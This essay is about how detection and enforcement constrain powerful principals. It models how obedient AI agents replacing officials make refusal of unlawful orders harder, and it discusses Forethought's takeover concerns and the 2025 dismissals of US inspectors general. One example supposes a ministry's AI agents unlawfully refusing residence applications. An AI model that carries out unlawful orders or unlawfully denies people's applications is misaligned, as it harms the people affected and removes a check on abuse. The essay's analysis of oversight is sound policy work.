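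Barry Weingast developed the argument in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If he abuses one group, he loses power only if both groups resist. Victims who resist alone suffer for it without removing him, so each group resists only if it expects the other to join in. A constitution can help by establishing in advance which acts everyone should resist. James Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) gives elections a similar role. Everyone knows when a vote is due, so a ruler who cancels it gives all his opponents the same signal to protest.

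Consider an official who has received an unlawful order. She gains 5 if she refuses and enough colleagues do the same, but loses 10 if too few join her. If q is the chance that enough will, she should refuse when

5q > 10(1 − q)

which means when q is above two-thirds. She may already know everything in a newspaper report about the order. But if the report convinces her that her colleagues know too, and raises her estimate of q from 50 to 80 per cent, she will refuse. Detection and enforcement are then no longer separate, because a finding that everyone sees also raises the chance that someone acts on it. If this is right, waiting for a powerful overseer before giving tools to the public would be a mistake.

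Olken's comment forms offer a little support. Villages that received them were no more likely to discuss corruption at a meeting than villages that received only invitations, but they were more likely to take serious action on a problem, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back. Olken suggests that villagers were more willing to side with a critic once they knew that many others agreed. However, the chance of serious action at a meeting rose by only 1.5 percentage points.

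The argument depends on three premises. The first is that people agree on what counts as a breach. A rule that nobody may switch off an agent's log is much easier to apply than a rule against "misusing" AI, which people will interpret differently. Even when a rule is clear, a ruler's supporters may accept that he broke it but decide he had a good reason.

People must also believe that others will act. Public findings can help, but in the Metaketa voter trials, giving people bad news in front of their neighbours made no clear difference to how they voted. Coordination can also protect a principal, as it did when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned.

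The third premise is that the ruler depends on people who can refuse to cooperate, which AI could change.

### When the ruler needs fewer people

If a ministry has 100 posts and needs at least 60 of them to carry out an order, 41 refusals are enough to stop it. The table shows what happens as obedient AI agents take over some of the posts.

| Posts held by AI | Posts held by people | Share of those people who must refuse |
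|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 41% |
| 30 | 70 | 59% |
| 50 | 50 | 82% |
| 60 | 40 | Even 100% is not enough |

Resistance becomes harder well before it becomes impossible, because each official has to believe that a larger share of her colleagues will join her. A few South Korean officers were able to delay the troops in December 2024 only because the martial law plan depended on them.

Forethought argues that takeovers usually require secrecy, since too many people would oppose them if they knew. This is a good reason to expose a plot while its leaders still need soldiers and civil servants. If the leaders no longer need them, opponents can know about the plot and still have no way to stop it.

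Rulers would probably still need some people, such as engineers at AI companies. Forethought suggests that machine-learning researchers currently have a lot of bargaining power and could pledge to boycott certain uses of their work. Their bargaining power may shrink if AI takes over their work too. Forethought also proposes rules that would require several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, or limit how much autonomous force one person can command. Such rules would make a commander depend on other people again, but a legislature would have to pass them while it could still enforce them.

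### The dismissal of the inspectors general

Principals can also remove the people who check them. Inspectors general are officials inside American government departments who investigate fraud, waste and abuse. They cannot punish anyone, but Congress and prosecutors can act on their reports. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 of them. According to AccessWDUN (2025), these included all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general, and each person dismissed received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings.

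The Inspector General Act (IGA) required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed reason for each dismissal, and he did neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. CBS News quotes Judge Ana Reyes's decision of 24 September: "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious." But she refused to reinstate them. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that she did not consider losing 30 days in office an irreparable harm, which they had to show to get their jobs back. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later.

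Reyes did not decide whether the Constitution allows Congress to restrict such dismissals at all, and paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a related one. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that the case had resumed by July 2026, when she told both sides to prepare for a ruling without a trial. The inspectors general had still won no remedy 18 months after losing their jobs. The president had nominated replacements for four of the eight by the summer of 2025.

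The weakness was in the remedy. Better information would not have helped, because the breach was public almost at once and the rule was precise. A duty to give notice can delay a dismissal but cannot prevent one that a president is determined to make. Mark Greenblatt, who lost his post at the Interior Department but did not sue, told Government Executive (2025) that the judge's recognition of the violation mattered and that he hoped it would lead to stronger protections. One model for these is the head of the Government Accountability Office, who has a 15-year term and whom Congress, not the president, can remove.

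Trump also dismissed Hampton Dellinger, who ran the office that protects federal whistleblowers. A judge ruled on 1 March 2025 that the dismissal was unlawful, but an appeals court soon let it take effect while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cleared to Oust Head of Whistleblower Office for Now*. Removing such people can affect every later case, because insiders have fewer safe places to report abuse and the remaining investigators have more to fear. If this halved both detection and enforcement in the original example, one abuse in 200 would end in punishment, instead of one in 50.

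### Four questions to ask about a project

Lack of information is more likely to be the main limit on oversight when someone above the principal is willing and able to act, as with a permit clerk, a mayor or a chief executive whose board has real control. For a president, weak enforcement is usually the bigger limit. The expected-sanction formula is too simple to settle a particular case, but anyone considering funding an AI tool for overseers can first ask four questions.

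1. Who will receive the findings? The answer should be a named office, and preferably a person who has agreed to read them. "The public" is too vague unless the plan also explains how people will learn that others know.
2. What can the recipient do? It may be able to stop an order, reverse it, dismiss someone or only make a recommendation. Its record is a better guide than its legal powers, so the funder should ask what happened after its last 20 comparable findings.
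3. How soon can it act? The useful comparison is with how long it takes for the harm to become permanent. The inspectors general waited exactly eight months for a decision on whether they could return to work.
4. What protects the recipient? The funder should find out who can dismiss its staff, cut its budget or lock it out of the records, and whether a court could reverse that in time. Sending findings to several bodies helps, but much less if one person can dismiss all their leaders on the same evening.

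Take a proposed tool that would detect when a ministry's AI agents unlawfully refuse residence applications. Its developers plan to send the findings to the ministry's internal inspector, who takes six months to make a recommendation and whom the minister can dismiss. Refused applicants have to leave the country within 30 days, so this plan would help almost none of them, however accurate the tool is.

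The developers could instead send each finding to the applicant's lawyer, who can ask a court to suspend the removal within days. The minister cannot dismiss the lawyer or the judge. If hundreds of applicants have no lawyer, the next grant should probably pay for legal help before it pays for a more accurate version of the tool.
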